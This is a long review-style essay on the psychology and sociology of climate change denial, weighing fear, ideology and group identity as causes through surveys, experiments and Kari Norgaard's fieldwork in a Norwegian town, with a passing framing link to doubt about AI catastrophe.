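# Fear, ideology and identity as causes of climate change denial, and what they suggest about doubt over AI catastrophe

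## What counts as denial, and how its causes can be told apart

Climate change denial means rejecting the view that the climate is warming, that humans are the main cause, or that the effects are serious. Almost all climate scientists agree that the planet is warming mostly because of human activity, but much of the public does not. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), a survey of 3,524 US adults, 48% gave human activity as the main cause of warming. Another 22% attributed it to natural patterns, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming, and 17% were not sure.

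Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists disagree mainly about whether people dismiss a grave threat out of fear, or out of loyalty and conviction. If people disbelieve because the threat frightens them, communicators should offer reassurance and a workable remedy, but if they disbelieve because their party does, reassurance is irrelevant and who is speaking matters much more. The same question comes up about doubt over AI catastrophe, meaning the belief that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

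### What people deny

Much of the vocabulary comes from outside climate research. *States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001), a sociologist's book about how people respond to knowledge of atrocities, sorts denials by their content. In literal denial, a person says the facts are false, for example that there was no massacre or that the planet is not warming. In interpretive denial, the person accepts the raw facts but gives them another meaning, as when officials call a forced expulsion a "transfer of population", or when someone grants that the climate is changing but says this is no crisis. In implicatory denial, the person accepts both the facts and their usual meaning, but not what they imply for feelings, morals or actions, as when someone agrees that warming is dangerous and man-made but says dealing with it is someone else's job.

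Cohen cautioned that a denial can be true, as it may be when someone says "there is nothing I can do." He also saw a paradox in the term, because strictly speaking people can only deny what they in some sense already know. Most climate researchers use the word more loosely, and count a man who tells a pollster that warming is natural as a denier without assuming that he secretly knows better.

Climate researchers also classify denial by which part of the science a person doubts. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, quoted in SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf*, distinguished doubt about the trend ("it isn't getting warmer"), about attribution ("it's getting warmer, but the sun is doing it") and about impacts ("we are warming the planet, and it will do little harm"). The categories in the two schemes do not correspond exactly. *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of 65 articles by Mendy,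 Karlsson and Lindvall (2024), places all of Rahmstorf's types under literal denial, but a person who doubts the impacts is also close to what the review describes as interpretive denial.

How much denial a survey finds depends heavily on which part of the science interviewers ask about. Poortinga, Spence and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertain Climate*, interviewed a representative sample of people in Britain in early 2010. They found that 15% thought the climate was not changing and 18% thought the causes were mainly or entirely natural, but 40% agreed that people exaggerate the seriousness of climate change. People who doubted one part of the science tended to doubt the others too. Across Europe, Bourke, Jabbour and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding climate change attitudes in Europe*, report that doubt that the climate is changing (trend doubt) ranges from 2.3% in Iceland to 16.5% in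 Russia, and doubt that humans are causing the change (attribution doubt) ranges from 4.0% in Spain to 15.4% in Lithuania.

Uncertainty is different from denial. In the British sample, 28% agreed that they were uncertain whether climate change is really happening, including about one in five of those who had just said that it was. Firm rejection is rarer than uncertainty. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 16% of US adults said global warming is not happening, but only 10% were very or extremely sure that it is not.

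### The frightened believer and the calm disbeliever

In everyday speech, "in denial" can describe two people who have almost nothing in common apart from their inaction. One accepts everything climate scientists tell her, finds it unbearable, turns off the news when the subject comes up and changes nothing in her life. Her neighbour thinks climate change is exaggerated and rarely gives it any thought.

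Many people are like the woman. The Yale and George Mason survey found that 66% of Americans are at least somewhat worried about global warming and that 69% rarely or never discuss it with family and friends, so at least 35% must be both worried and mostly silent. Silence is weak evidence of denial, since some of them may have nothing new to say. *Consistent or inconsistent*, a study of environmental behaviour, cites a survey in which 90% of people in the United Kingdom accepted that climate change is happening, but only 17% were ready to join a citizens' campaign about it. The questionnaire in *From eco-consciousness to apathy* (2025) includes items on this state of mind, such as feeling helpless about the problem or trying to avoid thinking about it. The sociologist Kari Norgaard found it throughout a Norwegian town during fieldwork described in Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in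 Norway* (2013).

Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports a poll that put worry about climate change among Republicans at a record low of 6%, while 71% of them thought that the news exaggerates global warming. But Poortinga and colleagues found that British sceptics also tended to have negative feelings about climate change, and that they held their opinions less firmly than believers did.

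A study showing that frightened believers avoid the subject is good evidence that fear causes implicatory denial, but it is no evidence that fear made the neighbour a disbeliever.

### Fear, ideology and identity

According to the fear account, people disbelieve or avoid a threat because believing in it would frighten them. Guilt can have the same effect. *Clinical Ecopsychology* describes such defence mechanisms as ways of coping with the unpleasant or unacceptable feelings the climate crisis causes.

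On the ideology account, people disbelieve a threat because it conflicts with their beliefs about how society and the economy should work. A committed supporter of free markets, for example, dislikes both the claim that unregulated industry is wrecking the climate and the claim that governments must step in. One version of this account is solution aversion, which means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Another is system justification, the tendency to see the existing social and economic order as fair and to defend it.

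On the identity account, disbelief marks membership of a political or cultural group, and people keep to it as they do to other group customs. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) studied a process of this kind in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*. In their survey experiment on support for an energy law, partisans' commitment to their party shaped how they interpreted information.

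Ideology and identity are easy to confuse, because most people with conservative convictions also belong to a conservative party. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if the party's leaders announced that climate change was real and urgent. Someone who doubts climate change because they hate regulation would go on doubting, and might leave the party, while someone who doubts it because their side does would change their mind.

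All three accounts describe motivated reasoning, which means seeking and weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. They differ over why the person wants that conclusion. They can also be true together. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, notes that in theory system justification reduces anxiety, so a person might defend the economic order partly because doubting it is frightening.

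A more radical challenge is that motives may have little to do with denial. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that the evidence fits equally well with people trying to get the facts right but disagreeing about which sources are credible. A Republican who trusts Republican commentators, and hears from them that the science is shaky, can come to disbelieve it without wanting to. Because this explanation makes many of the same predictions as the identity account, the identity account is hard to establish.

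### Four tests

The three accounts make different predictions about who disbelieves and about what changes their minds.

| Test | Fear account | Ideology account | Identity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does disbelief follow party? | No, it follows how threatened people feel | Yes, as far as party members share economic beliefs | Yes, even among people with the same economic beliefs |
| Does raising the threat raise disbelief? | Yes, above all when no remedy comes with it | Only among people who take the threat as an argument against the economic order | Only when the message seems to come from the other side |
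| Does the party gap widen with reasoning skill? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Does changing the remedy change belief in the problem? | Yes, if the new remedy looks more likely to work | Yes, if the new remedy suits the person's economic beliefs | Only if the remedy is a badge of one side |

Party is the easiest of these to measure. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans see human activity as the main cause of warming, and the gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. Fear alone doesn't explain this gap, since heat and floods threaten voters of both parties. If fear were the main cause, we would also expect more denial among young Republicans, who will live through more warming than old ones. But about four in ten Republicans under 30 accept the human cause, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over.

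It is harder to tell whether ideology or identity produces the party gap. Only 14% of conservative Republicans accept the human cause of climate change, compared with 31% of moderate and liberal Republicans. Among Democrats, 66% of moderates and conservatives accept it, compared with 87% of liberals. The spread within each party suggests that ideology matters, while the 35-point gap between moderate Democrats and moderate Republicans suggests that identity does. Neither reading is secure, because a "moderate" in one party may hold quite different economic views from a "moderate" in the other. A proper test has to compare people in different parties who share the same economic views.

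The threat test requires an experiment in which researchers give one randomly chosen group an alarming message and another a neutral one, then measure belief. *Environmental threat in France* describes two such studies, which examined whether threatening messages increase system justification and denial, and whether the effect depends on a person's politics. Adding a remedy to some of the alarming messages is most informative, because fear and ideology then predict opposite results. A remedy should calm frightened people and so reduce their disbelief, but if it is a new tax or regulation, it should provoke supporters of free markets and increase theirs. Mendy and colleagues found the literature divided on alarming messages in general. Some articles advise against fear, while others report that negative emotion can increase concern and support for action.

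If denial were mere ignorance, better reasoners in both parties would move towards the scientific view, and the gap between the parties would shrink. The gap should grow if people instead use their reasoning skill to defend a position they already favour. The Pew figures allow a rough test, with education standing in for skill. Among Democrats, acceptance of the human cause rises from 63% of those with a high school diploma or less to 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans it stays at about one in five, so the gap widens from roughly 40 points to roughly 70. The share of Republicans who blame natural patterns rises with education, from 29% to 48%. However, educated people also follow politics more closely, so they may simply know better what their side thinks. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection*, looked at thinking style directly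 and found no sign that conservatives are especially prone to unreflective thinking. A widening gap would count against the fear account, but it would not show whether ideology or identity was the cause, because people can use reasoning skill to defend a conviction as well as a group.

Changing the remedy does more to separate ideology from identity. The experimenter holds the science constant and varies only the proposed response, for example by replacing emissions rules with a market in clean technology. If conservatives then find the science more credible, their objection was at least partly to the remedy. Mendy and colleagues report that free-market framing can raise belief in climate change, but only among conservatives. That fits the ideology account, although free-market language also sounds like a fellow conservative talking. They also report that corrections from a Republican politician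 reduced misperceptions among people of all parties, while corrections from a Democrat did not, so the speaker matters too. An experiment that varied the remedy and the speaker independently would show how much each contributes.

### Correlation, variance and mediation

Most of the research consists of surveys, whose statistics are easy to read too much into. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, describes how closely the relation between two measurements fits a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect fit, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (a perfect fit, with both rising together).

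The square of *r* is the share of variance (the spread of people's scores around the average) that the two measurements have in common. If conservatism and disbelief correlate at 0.3, *r*² is 0.09, so differences in conservatism account for 9% of the spread in disbelief. Other influences and measurement error account for the remaining 91%. A correlation of 0.6 is twice as large but accounts for four times as much of the spread, 36%. Bourke and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) in which political orientation and values predicted climate attitudes better than education or gender did, but politics could still leave most of the spread in those attitudes unexplained.

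A correlation also does not show the direction of cause, which is a serious problem for the fear account. Believing in climate change makes people anxious. If anxiety also drives some people to disbelieve, the two effects could offset each other, leaving a correlation near zero between anxiety and belief even if fear caused a good deal of disbelief. Politics further complicates the correlation. *The role of parental identity in experiencing climate change anxiety* (2025) notes that people on the left report more climate anxiety and are also more likely to believe in climate change.

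Mediation is a claim about the route by which one thing affects another. A researcher might propose that conservatism leads to dislike of regulation, which in turn leads to disbelief. To test this, the researcher estimates the effect of conservatism on dislike of regulation (*a*), the effect of dislike of regulation on disbelief among equally conservative people (*b*), and whatever effect of conservatism remains once dislike of regulation is held constant (*c′*). In the simplest model the total effect is

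*c* = *c′* + (*a* × *b*).

If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *c′* is 0.1, the total effect is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, and two thirds of it comes through dislike of regulation.

The calculation gives just as clear a result when the researcher has the order of cause and effect wrong. People may have come to disbelieve in climate change first, perhaps because their friends did, and turned against regulation afterwards. A survey taken at one point in time cannot rule that out. Of the 93 European studies that Bourke and colleagues reviewed, 76 were surveys of that kind, six tracked attitudes over time, and two were experiments.

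## Denial as a defence against fear and guilt

Fear usually makes people pay attention to a danger, so supporters of the fear account have to explain how fear could lead someone to conclude that there is no danger. The best-known explanation comes from research on health warnings. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages change people's behaviour while others only make them defensive.

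### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In Witte's model, someone who meets a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges whether she can do anything about it. This depends on response efficacy (whether the recommended action would work) and self-efficacy (whether she could carry it out). For example, a smoker may be certain that quitting would protect his lungs but also that he will never manage it.

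People try to control the danger when both kinds of efficacy seem high. If either seems low, they feel unable to act on their fear, so they try to control the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, resent whoever raised it, or decide that the threat is exaggerated. The model therefore predicts that a more alarming message will help if it comes with a remedy people believe in, and may backfire otherwise.

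No single household can measurably slow climate change. *Climate change skepticism as a psychological coping strategy* (Haltinner and Sarathchandra, 2018) describes it as a complicated and costly problem over which individuals have little control, and argues that people tend to avoid information about such problems. For example, people who think they are likely to have a disease are more inclined to avoid screening for it.

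The model is less useful for explaining disbelief itself. Disbelief is only one of several forms of fear control, and the model also allows that some disbelievers were never afraid, since a person who judges the threat trivial from the start has no fear to control.

### Dire messages and the just world

Another proposed explanation is that some people doubt warnings about climate change to protect their belief that the world is just, meaning that people generally get what they deserve. Climate change conflicts with this belief because many of its victims will be children, or people in poor countries who did little to cause it.

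*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) reports two experiments on whether dire messages about global warming increase scepticism among people who believe the world is just. In the first, 97 students answered a questionnaire about whether the world is just and read a news article on global warming. Every version opened with the same facts, then ended with either catastrophic consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the bleak ending led to more scepticism than the hopeful one. In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences and then watched a video about the harm that warming would do to children. Volunteers whose sentences were about justice prevailing were afterwards more sceptical than the rest, and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

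The samples are small, and the hopeful article in the first experiment differed from the bleak one in offering solutions as well as in tone, so Witte's model would also predict less scepticism among its readers. The second experiment avoids this problem, but everyone in it watched the same alarming video, so it shows the effect of thinking about justice, not the effect of alarm. Haltinner and Sarathchandra cite the work to support the claim that promoting fear about climate change tends to increase inaction and scepticism. Feinberg and Willer's finding was narrower, since the reaction depended on how strongly people believed in a just world.

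### Reminders of death

Terror management theory starts from a more general fear, the fear of death. Its founders argued in 1986 that people want to live but know they will die, and that this knowledge would paralyse them without some defence against it. Their main defence is a worldview, such as a religion or a national way of life, that gives their lives a meaning that will outlast them.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of defence by their timing. Proximal defences come straight after a reminder of death, while the thought is still conscious, and are fairly sensible. Distal defences come later, when the thought is no longer conscious and people cling to whatever makes life seem valuable. *The impact of death priming on climate change denial* (Gerber and Anaki, 2024) illustrates the difference with research on sunbathing. People who had just thought about death intended to use more sun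 lotion, but after a delay and a distraction they intended to use less, which makes sense if a tan makes them feel attractive.

Gerber and Anaki expected climate denial to follow the same pattern. They predicted that everyone would take climate change more seriously immediately after a reminder of death. After a delay, Republicans would deny it more, because they would be defending a way of life that climate action seems to threaten. This second prediction combines the fear and identity accounts, since fear provides the motive but the person's group determines which belief it strengthens. By the same reasoning, a Democrat could become more convinced of climate change some time after the reminder.

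To test this, Gerber and Anaki recruited 219 Republicans and Democrats through Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Half answered 15 true-or-false questions about death, such as whether they were very much afraid to die, and half answered similar questions about pain. In each group, some participants went straight to a 16-item questionnaire on climate denial, scored from 1 to 6, while others spent five minutes on a word puzzle first.

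Among those who went straight on, the average denial score was 3.37 after the death questions and 3.69 after the pain questions. This is the clearer of the two results, and it is the opposite of what the fear account predicts, since people who had just thought about dying were more willing to accept an alarming fact. The gap between Republicans, who averaged 3.70, and Democrats, who averaged 2.89, was two and a half times as large.

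After the puzzle, Republicans who had answered the death questions scored 4.01, against 3.41 for those who had answered the pain questions. The theory predicts this rise, but the evidence for it is weak. A direct test found no significant difference in the pattern between the parties (p = 0.359, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 36% of the time). The effect among Republicans was statistically significant only when Gerber and Anaki adjusted for how politically active people were. Participants reported their political activity after the death questions, and the researchers acknowledge that thinking about death may have changed their answers. If it did, the adjustment could have created or removed a difference between the groups.

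The groups were also small, with 22 Republicans in one and 27 in the other. Among Republicans who answered only the pain questions, climate denial averaged 3.95 without the puzzle and 3.38 with it. Five minutes of word puzzles are unlikely to have caused that drop, so chance differences between groups this small may well be as large as the supposed effect of thinking about death. Gerber and Anaki call the delayed result preliminary and treat it only as a reason for larger studies.

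### Does the death-reminder effect replicate?

A larger study would have to deal with the troubled record of terror management research in general. Burke and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2010 and found that death reminders had an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), which is large for social psychology. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, suspect that such estimates are inflated. The first experimental test of the theory reported data from only 32 participants, and later ones used as few as 17. Small studies produce erratic results, and if journals mostly publish the striking ones, the published average will be too high.

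The best-known attempt to check was Many Labs 4, which Klein and colleagues published in 2022. They repeated a 1994 experiment on whether thinking about death makes people defend their country against criticism, with more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. Some laboratories had help from the original researchers, so that the team could see whether that help mattered. The team could not answer that question because they could not replicate the finding "under any conditions," a phrase that FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects* quotes from them.

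Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory (Pyszczynski is one of its founders), pointed out in 2020 that several laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required. When they kept only the laboratories that met the requirement, they found an effect in those that the original researchers had advised. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) addressed this kind of dispute by repeating the analysis under many different choices, using a method that can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence. It found evidence against the death-reminder effect.

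Other psychologists doubt that a failure across many sites should outweigh a long run of successes. One critic of terror management theory, who has argued with its supporters for over three decades, says his own laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times. This is some evidence for the effect, especially coming from an opponent, but it is hard to say how strong it is without knowing how many attempts failed. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, set out to use the effect and repeatedly failed to find it. When they pooled their results, the average did not differ significantly from zero. They could not tell whether the problem was the theory, their methods, recruiting people online, or changes in society since the early experiments.

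Rife and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether reminders of death bring death to mind at all. In 22 laboratories across 11 countries, 3,447 people wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Some then went directly to a word task, while others first read a news article about a renovated hotel. In one version of the task, participants completed fragments such as COFF_ _, which someone thinking about death is more likely to turn into "coffin" than "coffee". The reminders did bring death to mind, but the effect was stronger without the delay of reading the article.

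That is a problem for the idea that fear of death produces climate denial. Many terror management researchers expect death-related thoughts to be most active after a distraction, when people have stopped consciously suppressing them, and this is also when Republicans are supposed to become more sceptical. But there is better evidence for the immediate part of the process, where Gerber and Anaki found less denial.

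### Alarming people about the climate itself

Experiments that use messages about climate change test the fear account more directly. The two studies in *Environmental threat in France* each showed just under 150 students a landscape video of less than two minutes, in versions with no text, a text about gravity, or a threatening text. In the first study, the threat was that climate change would force France to restructure its whole system. In the second, it was that viewers would have to give up their habits. Neither threat significantly raised denial, and the students' politics made no difference to their reactions.

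This is weak evidence against the fear account, because the researchers never checked whether the videos made anyone feel threatened. Most of the students were young women who leaned slightly left, a group with little denial to begin with. Each study was also too small to reliably detect an effect that explained less than about 8% of the variance in denial. The immediate effect of Gerber and Anaki's death questions explained 4%, so the French studies could easily have missed an effect of that size.

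*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, said whether they would share climate information on social media, and could do a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees.

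None of the 11 interventions lowered average belief, not even the doom and gloom message, which should have done so if frightening people made them disbelieve. An exercise that made climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, although on the fear account it should have been among the most threatening. It raised belief even among people who had started below 35 points. An average can hide opposite reactions, and few participants were sceptics (the average belief was 85.7), but Vlasceanu and colleagues looked separately at people with different starting beliefs and reported no backfire on belief from the doom and gloom message.

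The message did increase willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, the largest gain of any intervention, and the increase extended to people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But it lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low to moderate, and participants who saw it planted fewer trees.

On the fear account, the drop in tree planting could be implicatory denial, with frightened people giving up because a few trees seem futile. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider that explanation, but they also suggest that people may simply have run out of patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. Fear might also have caused the fall in policy support, but so might annoyance among people who already disliked climate policies and felt that someone was trying to scare them into agreeing.

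### The exaggerated ostrich

Haltinner and Sarathchandra make the most direct argument that fear can produce outright disbelief. They begin with the "ostrich effect", the tendency to avoid information that might be upsetting, which researchers have found among investors when markets are unstable. They accept that this explains why some people ignore climate change, but not why others insist that it is false. To explain that, they draw on research linking belief in conspiracy theories to anxiety and powerlessness. A person who feels helpless may find the idea of a hoax more comforting, because exposing the culprits is easier than confronting a warming planet. On this view, some climate sceptics show an exaggerated ostrich effect, in which they avoid the threat of climate change by believing in a less frightening hoax.

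The 2018 article bases this argument on studies of other subjects and presents no new data on climate sceptics. Haltinner and Sarathchandra do draw a testable prediction from it, that giving such people more information should be counterproductive. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues tested something close to this in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025). They recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics and kept 935 for the analysis. Two thirds read one of 60 real news articles about climate change, and the rest read about an unrelated subject such as space exploration.

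Readers became more concerned about climate change, by 0.23 standard deviations, although other sceptics had predicted that the articles would backfire. Their support for climate policies and their donations did not change on average. The researchers also asked readers about ten positive and negative emotions and found no significant change in either kind across the whole sample. Only the strongest sceptics showed a slight rise in negative feeling, and their beliefs changed less than those of weaker sceptics.

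So most sceptics' doubt does not seem to be a fragile defence that any mention of the climate would disturb. But Tohidi and colleagues note that the articles had little emotional content, and a dry news report is a poor test of what fear does. Participants had also agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them, whereas people who avoid upsetting information would normally skip such articles.

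In *Feeling skeptical*, Haltinner, Ladino and Sarathchandra (2021) surveyed 1,000 people in the Pacific Northwest of the United States who rejected or were unsure about human-caused climate change, asking about their feelings. They also drew on interviews with 33 people in Idaho who did not believe in climate change. About a quarter of those surveyed thought climate change was a hoax. On scales from 1 to 7, this group scored 0.77 points lower on worry and 0.50 points lower on dread than other sceptics of similar politics, gender and religiosity. One interviewee, an evangelical Christian who blamed the hoax on the United Nations, attributed his lack of feeling to being "levelheaded".

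Haltinner and colleagues suggest that belief in a conspiracy may have soothed these people's fears. But people who think a threat is invented have no reason to worry about it, so they would be calm even if fear had played no part in their disbelief. The theory risks becoming impossible to refute if anxious sceptics count as proof that fear causes denial and calm ones as proof that denial has worked. A better test would measure how frightened people were before they came to disbelieve, and then follow them.

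Other answers fit the fear account poorly. Sceptics who felt more worry or dread about climate change were more supportive of environmental policies. Many also worried openly about pollution and the loss of habitats. One interviewee, Savannah, thought climate change was natural but wanted people to act to save animals from extinction. People like her can evidently tolerate bad news about the environment, so it is less likely that they reject climate science because they cannot bear it.

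### Guilt and a twenty-dollar temptation

Testing whether guilt leads to denial requires a different kind of experiment, because participants need to have done something they might want to excuse. Someone who flies often or drives a large car could feel less guilty by deciding that human activity is not to blame for warming. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested this idea in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*. They recruited a broadly representative sample of 4,000 US adults and tempted some of them to take money that would otherwise have gone towards fighting climate change.

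In the main part of the experiment, 800 people learned that $20 would go to a charity that fights climate change unless they chose to keep it. About 41% kept it. Participants then answered an unexpected question about how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming. They could earn up to $4 for an accurate answer, so a convenient but inaccurate one could cost them money.

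People who already doubt climate change have less reason to leave $20 with a climate charity, so those who kept the money would probably have differed from those who did not, even if nobody distorted their beliefs. Because simply comparing the two would have been misleading, Stoetzer and Zimmermann randomly assigned another 799 people to a control group. Its members divided $20 between two climate charities and could keep none of it, so they had no selfish choice to justify. If people distort their beliefs to justify themselves, the whole group that could keep the money should have reported more doubt among scientists than the control group did.

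They reported slightly less, with an average guess of 33.3 scientists in the tempted group and 35.6 in the control group, but the difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the effect of temptation ran from about 5.3 scientists fewer to 0.8 more. Even at the top of that range, if only the 41% who kept the money had changed their beliefs, their guesses would have shifted by an average of two scientists in a hundred.

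Two other comparisons gave the same result. Stoetzer and Zimmermann offered other participants a choice between a video that followed the science and one that downplayed climate change. About half chose the slanted video, whether they had been able to keep the money (49.7%) or not (51.5%). People also did not take the money significantly more often when they knew in advance that they could use the slanted video as an excuse.

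The average could conceal shifts in opposite directions. Most people left the donation alone, which may have made them feel more committed to the cause. In an exploratory analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some sign of this among people who already thought that few scientists had doubts. This commitment might have offset self-justification by the people who took the money, although the experiment gives no clear evidence of such self-justification.

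The stakes were low, too. A computer selected only one participant in ten for extra payment, and then applied either their donation decision or their answer to the belief question, so taking the $20 was worth about $1 on average. Guilt over a one-in-twenty chance of $20 may be a poor model of what a person might feel after decades of flying or a career in the oil industry. The experiment is also weak evidence about denial that builds up slowly, since participants answered the belief question within minutes of making their choice.

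People can also excuse themselves without disputing the science. IZA, the institute where Zimmermann is a research director, describes the study in *What motivates climate change denial?* (2024) and gives the example of holidaymakers who tell themselves that the plane would have taken off without them. This is implicatory denial, which a question about what climate scientists think would not detect. Stoetzer and Zimmermann add that some people may feel no guilt at all if those around them regard harming the climate as normal.

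Participants did differ by party. In the control group, where nobody could take any money, Republicans' average guess at the number of doubting scientists was 13 higher than Democrats'. Among those who chose a video without first being tempted, 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats picked the one that played climate change down. The questions could therefore detect real differences in belief. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that loyalty to a political group may be a stronger motive than the wish to excuse one's own behaviour, but they did not vary that loyalty, so their experiment cannot show whether it is.

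## How communities avoid a threat they know about

In the experiments on fear and guilt, each participant reacted to a warning or a temptation alone. Outside the laboratory, people hear bad news among family, neighbours and colleagues, and learn from them how much worry is normal. In *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), the sociologist Kari Norgaard studied how people in one Norwegian town dealt with climate change together. She described socially organized denial, in which people ignore information in response to social circumstances and through their dealings with one another.

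### The winter of 2000–2001

Norgaard spent about a year in a rural community of some 14,000 people in western Norway, which she gave the pseudonym Bygdaby. She attended local meetings, followed the local and national news, and noted which topics never came up. She also interviewed 21 women and 25 men for one to two hours each, among them farmers, students and retired shopkeepers from across the political spectrum. She began by asking about the main challenges facing the town, Norway and the world. When people did not mention global warming, as was often the case, she asked about the strange weather before turning to climate change directly.

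Norway suited her question because the usual explanations for inaction were weak there. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, and they read more newspapers than almost anyone else. Skeptical Science adds that people in rural Norway had heard relatively little of the organised misinformation circulating in the United States.

They also had plenty to notice that winter. November was 5°C warmer than the 30-year average, and the snow came about two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow, which took two weeks of round-the-clock work to make. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman drowned when it cracked beneath her. Between November and January, Norgaard counted 34 stories about climate change in the country's three largest newspapers.

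Residents themselves connected the milder winters to climate change. Eirik, a county employee, linked them to drought and famine abroad and to rising greenhouse gases. A few people had doubts. Lars, a local politician, was sure the climate was changing but not that pollution was responsible, though he thought it wise not to take the chance. Norgaard met nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant.

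Yet nobody discussed climate change at the strategy meetings of political, volunteer and environmental groups that Norgaard attended. *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026), by the climate researcher Mike Hulme, adds that residents did not write to the newspapers, pressure politicians or cut down on fossil fuels. Kjersti, a teacher in her thirties, told Norgaard, "We live in one way and we think in another." *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from Norgaard's 2011 book about the town, calls this condition a "double reality".

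### How a town keeps a subject at a distance

The process starts with unpleasant feelings. *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, another of Norgaard's articles on the town, lists helplessness, guilt, fear that ordinary life might not continue, and a threat to residents' sense of who they were. Vigdis, a student, became frightened whenever she stopped to think about melting ice and floods. Eirik felt guilty about flying south on holiday, but he did not want his children to miss what their friends had.

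Residents could not easily express such feelings, because local norms required them to be optimistic, stay in control and be "cool". In models of individual fear control, a frightened person pushes the thought away alone, but in Bygdaby other people made this easier by rarely bringing it up. Norgaard draws here on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that people learn from their community what to ignore, and that it then seems naturally irrelevant to them.

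Conversation norms allowed people to mention climate change in small talk. Residents often remarked on the odd weather, shook their heads and said *klimaendring* (climate change), but this seldom led to a discussion of what the town or the country ought to do.

Norms of attention directed people's thoughts towards the past and the local area. Bygdaby was full of monuments, traditional costumes and old customs, and Norgaard found it more normal there to think about events 200 years ago than about life 20 years ahead. A resident named Soren described the local focus after noticing an old badge opposing membership of the European Union. He said Norwegians like to pull the *nisselue*, a traditional hat, down over their shoulders so that they don't have to worry about what happens abroad. People who think mostly about local history will rarely think about melting ice caps or the 2050s.

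When the subject did come up, residents had stories that made it less uncomfortable. One portrayed Norwegians as simple, humane people who live close to nature. Norgaard calls this selective interpretation, because it leaves out the oil industry. Another, "Norway is a little land", compared Norway with a worse offender. Norwegian newspapers repeatedly reported that the United States produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gases with 4% of its population. The difference between the two countries was much smaller per person.

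### Why oil matters to the theory

Another type of story, which Norgaard calls a claim to virtue, presented a harmful act as a good one. The Norwegian government and the petroleum industry argued that new gas plants would help the climate because gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal. They also argued that Norway should extract more oil because its production emitted less per barrel than other countries' production did. Over ten years Norway tripled its oil and gas production. It had promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to keep its greenhouse gas emissions within 1% of their 1990 level, but by 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions were 20% higher.

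The claim about gas could be correct if the gas replaced coal instead of adding to it, so calling the claim denial does not refute it. Norgaard argues that Norwegians had a strong reason to accept it without looking closely, because their standard of living depended on oil.

Oil is also why Norgaard thinks a purely psychological account is inadequate. The people of Bygdaby thought of themselves as humane and close to nature, but they lived well on an industry that was warming the planet, and they felt guilty partly because of this contradiction. Keeping quiet helped them avoid the guilt, but it also left the country's oil policy unchallenged, and Norgaard concludes that they helped to legitimise it. She does not accuse them of greed, since people who did not care would have had no guilt to avoid. *The Power of the Periphery* (2020), a history of Norwegian environmentalism, likewise describes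 a policy that would make Norway look like a virtuous "pioneer country" to its own citizens and the world.

The economic half of the argument is less secure than the emotional half. Silence may have benefited the oil industry even if the industry was not the reason for it. Norgaard cites national surveys in which the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to less than 10% in 2001, while oil production grew. But worry also fell in the United States over the same years, though only from 35% to 28%. A better test would compare Bygdaby with a similar town in an equally rich country that has no oil.

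### Other explanations of the silence

People may say little about climate change because they have other things on their minds. *They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It* (Latkin, Dayton and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2021 survey of 805 US adults. About 63% had not discussed climate change with a friend or relative in the past month. Even among people who called the issue extremely important to them personally, 35% had not. Among all those who had not discussed it, 31% said the subject had not come up, and many others said it was not a priority or they did not care. Far fewer found it difficult to discuss (5.5% of people with higher incomes and 13.2% of those with lower incomes).

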